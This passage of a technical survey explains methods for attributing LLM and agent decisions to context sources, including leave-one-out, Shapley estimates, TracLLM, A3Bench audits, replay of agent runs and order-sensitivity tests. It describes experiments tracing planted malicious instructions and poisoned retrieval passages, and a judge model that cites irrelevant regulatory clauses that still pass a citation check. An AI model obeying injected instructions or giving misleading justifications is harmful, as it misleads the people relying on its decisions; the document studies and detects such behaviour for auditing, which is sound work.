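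They tested the method with between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ random maskings, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 sources, and measured $R^2$ on 1,000 other maskings of each input. Across four datasets, the method predicted the scores roughly 15% to 25% better than a LASSO fit. The LASSO's accuracy also stopped improving as the number of maskings grew, as one would expect if it was limited by missing interactions rather than too little data. *SPEX*, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, needed about ten times as many evaluations to reach the same accuracy.

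### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Measuring only the effect of removing each source on its own takes 101 evaluations for 100 sources. This can still take a lot of compute with a large model and a long context. AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel) combines several shortcuts, which carry different risks.

Caching introduces only rounding errors. A language model processes text from left to right, and its internal results at each position depend only on the text up to that point. If the experimenter removes the 60th of 100 sources, the software can reuse the stored results for the first 59. When each source is removed in turn, this saves about half of the computation.

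Grouping is riskier. With ten paragraphs of five sentences each, the experimenter first removes each paragraph in turn and keeps the two with the largest effects. The experimenter then uses only those two paragraphs as the context and removes their sentences one at a time. This takes 20 removals instead of 50, and half of them use a context one-fifth as long, so the total computation falls by a factor of about 4.5. But if two sentences in different paragraphs give the same information, removing either paragraph has little effect because the other still supplies it, so the first round discards both. A sentence in one of the remaining paragraphs may also look more important than it was in the full context, because its duplicate has been removed.

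Using a smaller model in place of the large one reduces computation the most. The smaller model reads the same context and scores the large model's response, so it doesn't have to be able to produce the response itself. Replacing a model of 70 billion parameters with one of 8 billion from the same family reduces computation by a factor of almost nine. A more careful version uses the small model only to discard unpromising sources, then scores the rest with the large one. On examples from HotpotQA, keeping half of the sources preserved 90% of the important ones. By Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's formula for computation, full leave-one-out with 50 sources takes only about 2.8 times as much computation as this version, because the large model still has to score 25 removals.

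Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. But they approximate the large model's own leave-one-out effects, so even a perfect approximation gives each of two redundant reports a score of zero. A stand-in's prior knowledge can also differ from the large model's. If the large model learned the shop's refund rules in training and the small one did not, the small model will depend on the policy more than the agent did.

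### Searching by groups

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to find the few texts that contributed most to an output, rather than to score every text. It divides the context into groups, scores each group (for instance by its Shapley value), keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and splits each of those in half. It then scores, selects and splits again until every remaining group holds a single text.

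With 200 texts and $K = 5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps five groups, splits each in two to make ten, and repeats this with groups of about 13, 7, 4 and 2 texts until each group is a single text. This takes six rounds and 58 group scores, so each sampled sequence needs about 58 evaluations instead of 200. The contexts also get shorter each round, because discarded texts do not return.

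The search relies on every group that contains an important text getting a high score. This can fail when a group contains both a text that supports the output and one that opposes it, because their effects may cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that the search succeeds when the output appears if and only if all the texts in some set are present, and also when it appears if and only if at least one of them is. In both cases, $K$ must be at least the size of the set.

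The refund case shows how narrow these conditions are. If a probability above 0.5 counts as approval, either report is enough and the guarantee applies. If the threshold is 0.8, approval requires the policy and at least one report, which fits neither situation. Because the proof uses Shapley values, the guarantee may not hold for estimates from only a few sampled sequences. When any one of five texts is enough, only the first one added in each sequence gets credit, so a small sample can leave some of the five with none.

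Wang and colleagues tested the search on contexts with planted texts. In one test, they inserted a malicious instruction five times into long documents from the question-answering dataset MuSiQue. In another, they took questions from the dataset NQ and planted five false passages per question in the collection from which a system retrieves 50 passages. For each method, the table gives the share of reported texts that were actually malicious and the computing time.

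| Method | Planted instructions | Seconds | Planted passages | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each text alone | 94% | 4.2 | 87% | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192.1 | 24% | 32.5 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68% | 455.9 | 82% | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 72% | 410.7 | 83% | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 403.7 | 89% | 144.2 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the planted texts were redundant by design. That redundancy also explains why testing each text alone matched TracLLM on the planted instructions and came within two points of it on the planted passages, in about a hundredth of the time. Testing each text alone takes as many evaluations as leave-one-out, but each one uses a very short context. The advantage would disappear for texts that work only in combination, such as the two facts needed to compare the heights of Alice and Charlie. The sampled Shapley values came from only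 five or ten sequences, which Wang and colleagues chose to match TracLLM's computing time, so those figures do not show how well the Shapley value could perform with more computation.

### Attention, gradients and sketches

Some methods estimate dependence without removing any sources. As a baseline for ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up the model's attention to each source's tokens, averaged over all attention heads. This needs only one pass, but it assumes that attention measures influence. A model has to attend to something even when no source matters, and a long source can have a high total just because it has many tokens. Attention scores are best used to choose which sources to remove first.

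Gradients come closer to measuring an effect, because they show how fast the score would change if the source's internal representation changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every token. But this rate can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the source completely, because it may not stay constant as the change grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a plain gradient method had a precision of only 6% on the planted instructions and 11% on the planted passages.

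Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, start from gradients and correct them. They give each source a dial $w_i$ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed) and scales down the attention other tokens can pay to it. At 1, the source is hidden while the other tokens keep their positions. The algorithm then estimates the score with each dial, in turn, at 1:

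1. Compute the score and its gradient with all the dials at 0. The gradient gives a straight-line estimate of every removal at once.
2. Choose a random direction that turns all the dials together by different amounts, and compute how the gradient curves along it.
3. Use the random amounts to isolate each source's own curvature. The contributions of the other sources cancel out on average.
4. Repeat with new directions, and average the results after discarding the most extreme ones.
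5. Remove the sources with the largest estimated errors for real, and use their exact scores.

The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. The score can be written as a sum of terms of first order, second order and so on in the dials. If $T^{(r)}$ holds all the coefficients of order $r$, and $\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, stability requires

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1$$

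where $\alpha$ is a function that sets the overall scale. Roughly, the high-order terms have to die away quickly. If $\alpha(4)$ is finite, the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out scores to within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$, with a constant probability such as 99%, in a number of evaluations of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This expression does not depend on the number of sources, so a context ten times as long needs no more evaluations, although each one takes longer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to queries of this kind can cut the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor.

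The constant factor is large. With the values in their proof, an $\varepsilon$ of 1/16 and a 99% chance of success take about 13,500 evaluations, so the guarantee saves no evaluations over removing each unit directly unless the context has more removable units than that. Constants in proofs tend to be larger than practice requires, and their experiment used only eight random directions per trial. But they tested only one prompt, with 12 short passages and the answer in the seventh, on a model of about a billion parameters. They note that removing each of the 12 directly may be faster.

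The evidence for stability is also limited. The estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders, but the condition covers every order. These estimates were made with the seventh passage fixed in place, after its effect had been computed exactly, so the test left out the only passage that mattered much. Like AttriBoT, the method estimates only leave-one-out effects, so it also misses redundant sources.

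### Comparing estimates on recorded agents

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues built A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 auditing questions about the recorded actions of simulated agents. The questions ask which policy rule governed an action, where an argument value came from, how an earlier failure led to a later action, or what led to an unsafe action. Each question has exactly one correct source, and the typical context is 22 or 23 steps long.

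GPT-5.6 proposed the labels and people reviewed them. Two reviewers then checked whether each label named the right source. They agreed in 97.2% of the 109 cases that both examined, but at least one of them flagged 246 of the 1,396 labels (17.6%) because another source was also plausible. They settled these by discussion. The agreement was high partly because the reviewers were judging a proposed answer, which is easier than finding the same answer independently.

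The main comparison covers 1,041 questions about an agent that ran on GPT-4.1. Each method scored the recorded action with a small open model, without access to GPT-4.1. The comparison includes ContextCite, leave-one-out, prefix scoring, and the paper's own gradient method. Prefix scoring credits each step with the change it makes when added to the steps before it. The gradient method has the small model choose between the recorded action and an alternative without the detail in question, measures how sensitive that choice is to each token, and gives extra weight to tokens related to the auditor's question.

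| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Granite 3.3-2B | SmolLM3-3B | Passes per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 42.4% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 64 | 9.9 to 16.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 45.2% | 32.5% | 34.3% | 41 | 9.6 to 12.9 |
| Prefix scoring | 25.9% | 0.1% | 6.5% | 41 | 6.1 to 7.1 |
| New gradient method | 37.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1 to 2.8 |

The percentages are the share of questions for which the method ranked the labeled source first. The new method was much faster and clearly ahead on two of the models, but on Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out and ContextCite ranked the labeled source first more often. Leave-one-out still led on that model, 48.6% to 41.4%, after the researchers dropped the questions with flagged labels. The new method did better there only on less demanding measures, such as how often the labeled source was among its top three (70.9%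 against 62.4%).

The comparison also favours the new method because it is the only one that takes the auditor's question as input. The others produce one ranking per action, so if two questions about the same action have different answers, that ranking must be wrong for at least one of them.

The more important caution is that the labels mark the visible basis of an action, meaning the step where the relevant information first took effect in the record, and not what the agent's decision depended on. In one case, a shop's agent looks up an old order at step 12 and finds the postcode 77242. It uses the postcode to change one address at step 17 and another at step 18. When asked where the postcode in step 18 came from, the full system, which combines the rankings of all three small models, chose step 17 and was marked wrong because the correct answer is step 12. But if someone deleted step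 12 from the context, the agent could still copy the postcode from step 17. The two steps are redundant when the agent makes the decision, so an accurate leave-one-out estimate for step 12 might well be near zero. In 73.3% of its errors on questions about argument values, the system chose a later mention of this kind.

A smaller set of 255 questions supports the same conclusion. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B for these questions, and because that model is open, the researchers could apply their method to it directly. Granite's 2-billion-parameter model reproduced the agent's actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, yet it ranked the labeled sources higher. This suggests that the labels record which step a careful reader would point to, rather than what Qwen3.5-9B depended on. A high score on A3Bench is therefore good evidence that a method helps auditors find the origin of a value or rule,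 but it is not evidence that the method's scores accurately estimate a causal effect. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim such accuracy.

### Choosing a method and checking the result

With up to about ten sources and access to token probabilities, the simplest method is to score every combination. Ten sources take 1,024 evaluations, and every measure in the earlier tables can be calculated from the scores without assuming sparsity or hierarchy. If each score has to come from counting outcomes over 20 runs, ten sources take 20,480 runs, and the practical limit is probably closer to six or seven.

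Longer lists often contain near-duplicates, such as the same tool result fetched twice or a memory that copies a message. Merging each set of duplicates into one source shortens the list and removes the redundancy that makes leave-one-out misleading. Merging 20 sources into eight groups reduces the number of combinations from about a million to 256. If a merged source matters, the experimenter can then score its members separately. Merging only helps with duplicates that the experimenter recognises, and redundant sources can look nothing alike, as with the genuine release date for *Andor* and the injected instruction to output it. Removing the top few sources together and checking whether the decision changes can help detect this kind of redundancy.

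When the list is still too long for exact calculation, an estimate needs a test on ablations that played no part in fitting it. The experimenter draws new subsets, scores the decision with each one and compares the scores with the predictions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two, known as the linear datamodeling score:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\{v(S_k)\},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_k} w_i\bigr\}\Bigr)$$

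A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, so $R^2$ or the average error should be reported with it. If the scores come from repeated runs, sampling noise limits how high the rank correlation and $R^2$ can go, and a second batch of runs on the same subsets shows what that limit is.

The test subsets must also resemble the contexts the experimenter cares about. In the refund case, the linear model's rank correlation with the true probabilities is 0.80 over all eight combinations, but −0.27 over the full context and the three contexts with one source missing. In those four contexts, the model predicts that removing the policy does the least damage, but it is the only one of the three removals that does any. Random subsets with half of the sources missing would hardly ever reveal this error in a long context, so an experimenter who wants to know what happens when one or two sources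 fail should include those removals in the test set.

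## Sources that act through the agent's earlier steps

Unlike a model that answers a single question, an agent keeps working after it reads its first sources, so what it reads early affects what enters its context later. Suppose the shop's agent reads the courier record at step 2, notes "parcel confirmed lost" at step 3, searches for the rules on lost parcels at step 4 and approves the refund at step 9. If an experimenter deletes the courier record from the context at step 9, the context still contains the note and the rules that the agent found because of the record. The agent will probably still approve the refund, even though it might never have reached that step without the record.

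### Frozen replay and re-run

*Frozen replay* changes a source at the moment of decision and keeps the recorded earlier steps unchanged. A *re-run* changes the source where it first appears and has the agent redo every later step. Scoring combinations of sources in a recorded context is frozen replay. *From Evidence to Action* used re-runs, because its agents started every case from scratch with the record already missing.

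Frozen replay shows whether the final decision depends directly on the source, with the agent's earlier steps held fixed. A re-run shows whether the agent would have reached the same decision if the source had never been available, which someone needs to know before disconnecting a data feed.

Re-runs take far more computation than frozen replay. If a source arrives at step 5 of a 30-step run, 20 re-runs with the source and 20 without it take about 1,000 agent steps. Frozen replay takes 40 steps, or two passes through the model if token probabilities are available. A re-run also needs a safe copy of every system that the agent can change, and each additional step adds random variation.

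Frozen replay can create a situation that would never arise, such as a context that contains a note about a courier record but not the record itself. The mismatch is worse if the source has already led the agent to change something outside the context. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that correcting an error in an agent's history does not repair the files that the error damaged. Measuring the error's total effect requires going back to before it happened, or changing the history and the files together.

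### A risk score and the notes written after it

In another invented case, an agent reads a transaction's risk score, investigates, writes notes and decides whether to flag the transaction. A high score always leads to notes that describe a high risk, and a low score to notes that describe a low risk. The table gives the probability that the agent flags the transaction for each combination of score and notes in the final context.

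| | Notes high | Notes low |
|---|---|---|
| Score high | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score low | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the recorded run, the score and the agent's notes are both high. Frozen replay lowers the score only at the last step and leaves the notes high, so the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7. In a re-run with a low score, the agent also writes different notes, and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2. An auditor who used only frozen replay would miss most of the score's influence.

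Let $p(s, n)$ be the probability of a flag when the agent sees score $s$ at the end and has notes written after score $n$. The *direct effect* of raising the score changes only the score that the agent sees at the end, and the *indirect effect* changes only the notes:

$$\text{direct} = p(\text{high}, \text{low}) - p(\text{low}, \text{low}) = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$$

$$\text{indirect} = p(\text{low}, \text{high}) - p(\text{low}, \text{low}) = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$$

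$$\text{total} = p(\text{high}, \text{high}) - p(\text{low}, \text{low}) = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$$

The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.8, not 0.7, because the score and the notes are partly redundant. Raising the score adds 0.3 when the notes are low but only 0.2 when they are high. Making the changes one after the other splits the total exactly, into either 0.3 for the score and then 0.4 for the notes, or 0.5 for the notes and then 0.2 for the score. Both splits are valid, so an experimenter should report the starting point along with the effects.

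Real notes don't follow the score so reliably. Suppose they describe a high risk after 80% of high scores and 10% of low ones. Averaging over the notes gives a direct effect of 0.29, an indirect effect of 0.35 and a total effect of 0.57.

### An audit of a whole pipeline

In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule and colleagues measured these effects in their system for finding illicit Bitcoin transactions, along with each component's share of the credit. One model scores each transaction's risk, and another scores the wallets linked to it. An investigator agent gathers evidence with a limited number of tool calls, and a compliance agent retrieves clauses from regulations. A judge, usually Llama 3.1 8B, gives a verdict. A gate then cancels a flag if the cited clauses don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule flags the case if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge and gate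 decided.

When the researchers switch off the judge, the gate or the rule, they replace it with the fixed output described earlier. The investigation has no such replacement. It ran once per case, and every test of that case used the same evidence.

The first layer of the analysis calculates each component's degree of responsibility for one recorded case. The second calculates Shapley values, where $v(S)$ is the probability of a flag when only the components in $S$ are running. The third measures the direct and indirect effects of the risk score by giving the judge one score and the rules another.

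There were 120 cases: 80 licit transactions and 40 "hard" ones linked to an illicit wallet. The second layer gave these average credits:

| Cases | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 licit | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The full system flags a case with probability 0.587, and the wallet rule gets about 94% of the credit for that probability. The judge's share is 20% and the gate's is −15%, because the gate mostly cancels the judge's flags. All of the judge's credit comes from licit transactions, where every flag is a false alarm.

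The rule's large credit doesn't show that it is accurate. Only 8 of the 40 hard transactions were themselves illicit, and the rule fired on 4 of those. On a separate set of hard cases, the system flagged 46% of the illicit transactions and 37.5% of the licit ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the first runs by Chaughule and colleagues, the server shortened long prompts without warning, and the judge never flagged a hard case. A component that never acts always gets a Shapley value of zero, so those runs did not show how the judge would behave with its full instructions. When the researchers repeated the test with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge gave no verdict in 70% of cases, and its credit was indistinguishable from zero. The gate's credit changed from −0.087 to +0.095. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the judge gave a verdict every time.

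Negative controls can catch other errors. In one control, an artificial pipeline had an extra component that nothing read, and that component had to get zero credit. In another, the researchers repeated a request with the same random seed and had to get the same reply. They also identified three controls that could fail only if the code was wrong, such as checking that a rule that does not fire gets zero credit. They did not count these three as evidence about the system.

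### Evidence or score?

Chaughule and colleagues tested the judge alone on 76 sets of evidence to see what it relied on. They changed only the risk score, from 0.10 to 0.90, and measured how much the share of flags rose. The table covers 28 cases they wrote with plainly stated facts and 24 real Bitcoin transactions with anonymous numerical features. The neutral prompt describes the score as an uncertain estimate.

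| Judge | Written cases, original prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, original prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 points | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The original prompt tells the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier based on the score, so following the score is partly obedience. It is also sensible when the other evidence is unreadable. But Llama 3.1 8B followed the score even when the facts clearly contradicted it, in 96% of calls. (The zero for Qwen2.5 14B is not a sign of independence, since that model never flagged a Bitcoin transaction under the neutral prompt.)

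The regulations had much less influence. With the score hidden, the researchers replaced the relevant clauses in the written cases with clauses about a different kind of offence. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 90% of the violations, down from 100%. It often quoted an irrelevant clause as its reason, and the quotation passed the system's citation check because the words were in the retrieved text.

In the full system, the judge flagged nothing when the score was 0.1 and everything when it was 0.9. But the score had very little effect on the final flags (0.037, as reported earlier) because the gate cancelled nearly all of the judge's flags.

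Escalation to a suspicious activity report is a real example of direct and indirect effects that don't sum to the total. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9 had a direct effect of 0.32, as reported earlier. The indirect effect was exactly zero, because the fixed rules block escalation whenever the score they receive is below 0.70, whatever the judge receives. The total effect was about 0.41. It was larger than the direct effect because, once the rules received the high score, the different clauses the judge cited also affected escalation.

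### Why hiding the score was not enough

Hiding the score from the judge is a simple way to try to make it decide from the evidence. When Chaughule and colleagues did this, Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 120 cases. Qwen2.5 14B was more selective, but among licit transactions it flagged 72% of those with high scores and 37% of those with low scores, even though it saw no scores.

The investigator had seen the scores when it gathered the evidence. Using only features such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had reached its step limit, a classifier could distinguish high-score from low-score cases with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.49 with shuffled labels. The evidence therefore still carried information about the score after the score was removed, as the notes did in the invented case.

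Chaughule and colleagues attribute this pattern to the investigator having seen the score. That is likely, but high-score transactions may also have more linked wallets or stranger histories, which would lead to more lookups even if the investigator never saw the score. Separating these explanations requires re-running the investigation with the score hidden from the start.

Because the investigation is frozen, the "total effect" in their third layer includes the score's effects through the judge and the fixed rules, but not its effect on what the investigator chose to look up. For the whole system, the figures of 0.037 and 0.41 are therefore closer to results from a frozen replay than from a full re-run.

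### When another component acts first

In *pre-emption*, one cause produces an outcome before another cause that would have produced it can act. Two reasonable measures can disagree about such cases. Chaughule and colleagues changed the wallet rule so that it could also clear a flag if the flag had passed the gate and every linked wallet scored below 0.50. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already rejected every flag, so the changed rule never cleared one, but it still had a Shapley value of −1/6.

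The value is easy to check if the judge always flags the case:

| Components running | Final result |
|---|---|
| Judge | Flag |
| Judge and gate | No flag |
| Judge and rule | No flag |
| Judge, gate and rule | No flag |
| Any combination without the judge | No flag |

The rule changes the result only when it is added after the judge and before the gate. This happens in one of the six possible orders, where the rule lowers the result from 1 to 0.

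The rule's degree of responsibility is zero. It would be 1/2 under the simple definition given earlier, because switching off the gate makes the rule decisive. Chaughule and colleagues use a stricter definition, based on work by Halpern and Pearl, which also requires the decision to stay the same when the rule is held to what it did in the recorded case. The rule did nothing in that case, so with the gate off and the rule still inactive, the flag goes through and the requirement fails. The gate's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 because the rule is now a backup.

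The Shapley value reflects what the rule can do across different configurations, while responsibility covers only what it did in one case. The two measures can disagree about sources in the same way. If the shop's agent finds the courier record first and stops searching, the warehouse message never enters its context and plays no part in that refund. But if the agent is re-run without the courier record, it might find the message and still approve the refund.

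### Withdrawing a tool

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) removes an agent's tools instead of pieces of recorded text. The agent answers a request with all its tools, then answers it again with different subsets of them. The score $v(S)$ for a subset $S$ measures how similar in meaning the new answer is to the original. AgentSHAP estimates each tool's Shapley value from these scores. Because the agent starts from the beginning with each subset, the scores include any effect a tool has on later steps.

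The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and eight tools from the benchmark API-Bank, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. The method always tests removing each tool on its own, then samples other subsets. Sampling half of them took about 130 runs instead of 256. With 20 tools, sampling half would still take more than 500,000 runs.

In a test with four irrelevant tools added, the expected tool had an average value of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven requests. Removing the tool with the highest value lowered the similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the tool with the lowest value. This comparison is partly circular because the values were calculated from the same measure of similarity.

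The score also measures how much the agent's answer changes, not how good it is. A model can work out (5 + 6) × 3 without a calculator, yet the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 for that request. Without the calculator, the agent may have given the right answer in different words. Horovicz notes that the method doesn't measure how tools work together or the effect of the order in which the agent calls them.

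### Starting again from the middle

Re-running an agent from the middle of a task avoids repeating the earlier steps, but the experimenter has to restore the situation at that point. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains when this works. If the record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and decisions about which agent acts, a re-run from the record is a fair sample of what could have happened. The experimenter can redraw a random component that isn't in the record, but this adds noise. If the record omits anything else that affects the next steps, the re-run isn't guaranteed to be a fair sample.

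Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that their own software's saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. They had saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored copies of each state and continued them with a fixed program instead of a language model. The copies of each state started with the same random seed and always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Restoring the position in the random sequence removed every difference.

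Comparing copies that share a random seed cannot reveal this error, so a reliable comparison has to include the original run or one rebuilt by repeating its steps. Without a shared seed, the copies disagreed among themselves in 17 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and in 22 at the higher one. Checking only the final grade would also have missed the error, because the grade was the same every time in this test. An experimenter who averages over many random continuations may not need an exact match, but the restored runs must still have the same distribution of results as the original.

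Even after a perfect restoration, an agent may not repeat its recorded actions, which leaves a noise floor in the measurements. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restored coding agents' runs to the point 30% or 70% of the way through, then let either the same model or a different one continue. The restored commands reproduced the recorded return codes in 707 of 708 branches. Yet with random sampling switched off, a 4-billion-parameter model still departed from its own recorded actions in 90% to 96% of branches, and a 14-billion-parameter model did so in about half. The two models ran with different numerical formats, so the difference is not necessarily due to their size.

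After an early switch to a different model, the new actions matched the recorded ones for only the first 3% to 8% of the remaining steps. Replacing the model is a much bigger change than removing a source, so these percentages do not predict how much removing a document would change the agent's actions. The same-model branches are the useful precedent. An experimenter should re-run the unchanged context from the same point and attribute to the source only the difference beyond what those re-runs show.

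### An empty message is not an ordinary alternative

When one agent's message is a source for another, removing the message compares its effect with that of having no message. An experimenter may instead want to compare it with what the first agent might otherwise have written. In an invented example, a particular plan leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, the planner's usual plans do so 60% of the time, and working without a plan does so 50% of the time. The plan raises accuracy by 20 percentage points over no plan, but by only 10 over a usual plan.

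Chen and colleagues call the difference between usual messages and an empty one the *ablation bias*. If $V(o)$ is the expected reward when a later agent reads the context $o$, the bias is

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{usual}}[V(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{empty}}[V(o)], \qquad |B| \le (\max V - \min V) \times \mathrm{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of contexts with the usual messages and the distribution with an empty message. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. When the later agent reads the message word for word, TV is close to 1, so the size of the bias depends on how strongly the reward responds. More runs cannot remove the bias, because they only make the same biased estimate more precise.

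The bias adds the same amount, here 0.10, to the value of every plan the planner could have written at that point, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. Comparisons between different agents or steps can be wrong, however. If the question is whether to remove the planner altogether, comparing with an empty message is correct and there is no bias.

Chen and colleagues measured the bias in a team of three agents that plan, solve and check maths problems. They removed the first agent's plan on 150 problems and looked more closely at the 75 where the choice of plan most influenced the final answer. On 52 of these, different plans had different success rates. The average bias on those 52 was only +0.02, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from −0.08 to +0.19. The bias was exactly zero on 22 of the other 23. They found no detectable difference between replacing the plan with an empty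 message and replacing it with a fixed placeholder.

The mean absolute bias was 0.20 on the 52 problems. Part of that must be sampling noise, since each plan had only four runs and random errors do not cancel when absolute values are averaged. Still, removing a plan did little harm on average in this team, and sometimes seemed to help.

Chen and colleagues value a message by comparing it with alternative messages rather than with no message. They sample several alternatives, let the rest of the team continue from each, and compare the average rewards. Rankings based on four continuations per message had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on a separate set of 16. The correlation between two sets of 16 was 0.73, and a model trained to predict the values reached only 0.29. But when they split the four continuations into two halves, the agreement between the halves was 0.64 for the first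 message in a team of two and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longer chain, the first agent only restated the problem, so its messages differed little.

### Comparing credit scores with replayed alternatives

Several methods try to identify the step that caused an agent to fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same agent, continues the run and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model suggest $K$ corrections to a step, re-executes everything after it and counts the step as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. A step can meet this criterion by chance. If a run succeeds one time in five regardless of the step, five attempts produce at least one success 67% of the time. Repeating the original action the same number of times would reveal this.

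Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, included that comparison. The study uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the agent. Zhang took 43 recorded runs, chose four turns from each and compared the original action $a$ with four alternatives $a_1, \dots, a_4$:

$$A = p(a) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p(a_k)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent completes the task after taking the action and continuing normally. The original action also had to be replayed, because one recorded success or failure is weak evidence of its $p$. Each action had 16 continuations in each of two independent sets, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

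The Pearson correlation between the two sets, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, was 0.736, but the rank correlation was only 0.330. This is likely because a few turns had large effects while most had effects near zero, and the order of those small effects was mostly noise. The ranks agreed better within individual runs, with a median correlation of 0.600, although 14 of the 43 runs had too many ties to calculate one. Even with 16 continuations per action, only 3 of the 172 turns had an effect clearly different from zero.

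Zhang also compared replays from an earlier stage, which had three continuations per action, with two credit scores that take less compute. For one score, a larger language model judged each step as harmful, neutral or helpful. Its median rank correlation with the replayed effects was low, at 0.114, but distinguishable from zero. The other, "implicit credit", depends on how likely an action looks once the outcome is known, and its correlation was 0.019. The scores are not necessarily poor, because the replay ranking is very noisy with only three continuations per action.

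A final experiment tested whether the scores could help rescue 30 failed runs. It used a score to select the turn to change, the first set of continuations to select the best of the four alternative actions at that turn, and the second set to measure that action's success. When the score was implicit credit, the new action succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original one, but only 3.33 points more often than applying the same procedure at a randomly chosen turn, with an interval from −2.08 to 13.33. Trying other actions clearly helped, but the experiment could not establish that implicit credit selected a better turn than random choice.

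## Testing whether the order of the sources changes the decision

Removing a source shows whether its presence affects the decision, but its position in the context can matter too. Suppose the shop's agent has a courier record that lists the parcel as lost and a warehouse message reporting that someone has found it. If the agent pays when the courier record comes last and refuses when the warehouse message comes last, the decision depends on the order, because both contexts contain the same text.

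To test for this, the experimenter keeps the text of every source fixed and changes only its place:

1. Decide which sources can move without changing what the context means.
2. Choose the orders before running anything, and use the same ones for every model.
3. Run the agent several times on each order.
4. Convert the decisions to a common form, so that only real changes count.
5. Calculate how often two runs disagree when their orders differ, and how often they disagree when their orders are identical.
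6. Subtract the second rate, which is the noise floor, from the first.

If runs with different orders disagree 30% of the time and identical repeats disagree 10% of the time, the excess is 20 percentage points.

Labels can spoil this comparison. If the documents in the context are numbered, moving one either changes its number or leaves the numbers out of order, and a label can influence the decision by itself. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, reassigned the letters labeling ten candidate diagnoses without moving the diagnoses. Final outcomes changed in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases, depending on the model.

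### Disagreement and direction

For a decision with two possible outcomes, let $p$ be the probability of a refund in one order and $q$ the probability in another. The excess disagreement for that case is

$$[p(1-q) + q(1-p)] - [p(1-p) + q(1-q)] = (p-q)^2$$

Suppose the agent grants a refund in 90% of runs with one order of the sources and in 70% with the other. Two runs with different orders then disagree 34% of the time, while two runs with the same order disagree 30% of the time on average. The excess is only 4 points, although the chance of a refund differs by 20. For a single case, it is better to compare the two probabilities directly. The excess is more useful across many cases, because order may favour a refund in some and a refusal in others, and these changes would cancel if the differences in probability were averaged.

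Some studies count a case as changed if any of several orders produces a different answer. This count grows with the number of runs. If each run departs from the usual answer 5% of the time by chance, two runs disagree 9.5% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 26% of the time. Measuring the noise floor therefore requires repeating one order as many times as there are different orders in the test.

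### When order carries meaning

Some sources can't move freely. A tool's result makes no sense before the call that requested it, and a customer's "yes, that one" depends on the question before it. The order of ranked search results shows which one the search engine rated highest, so moving the fifth result to the top falsely suggests that it is the most relevant.

Records of events are easier to reorder if each one states its date, because the experimenter can then move a record without changing its date. If a record has no date, the agent may infer one from the record's position, in which case moving the record changes the evidence as well as the order.

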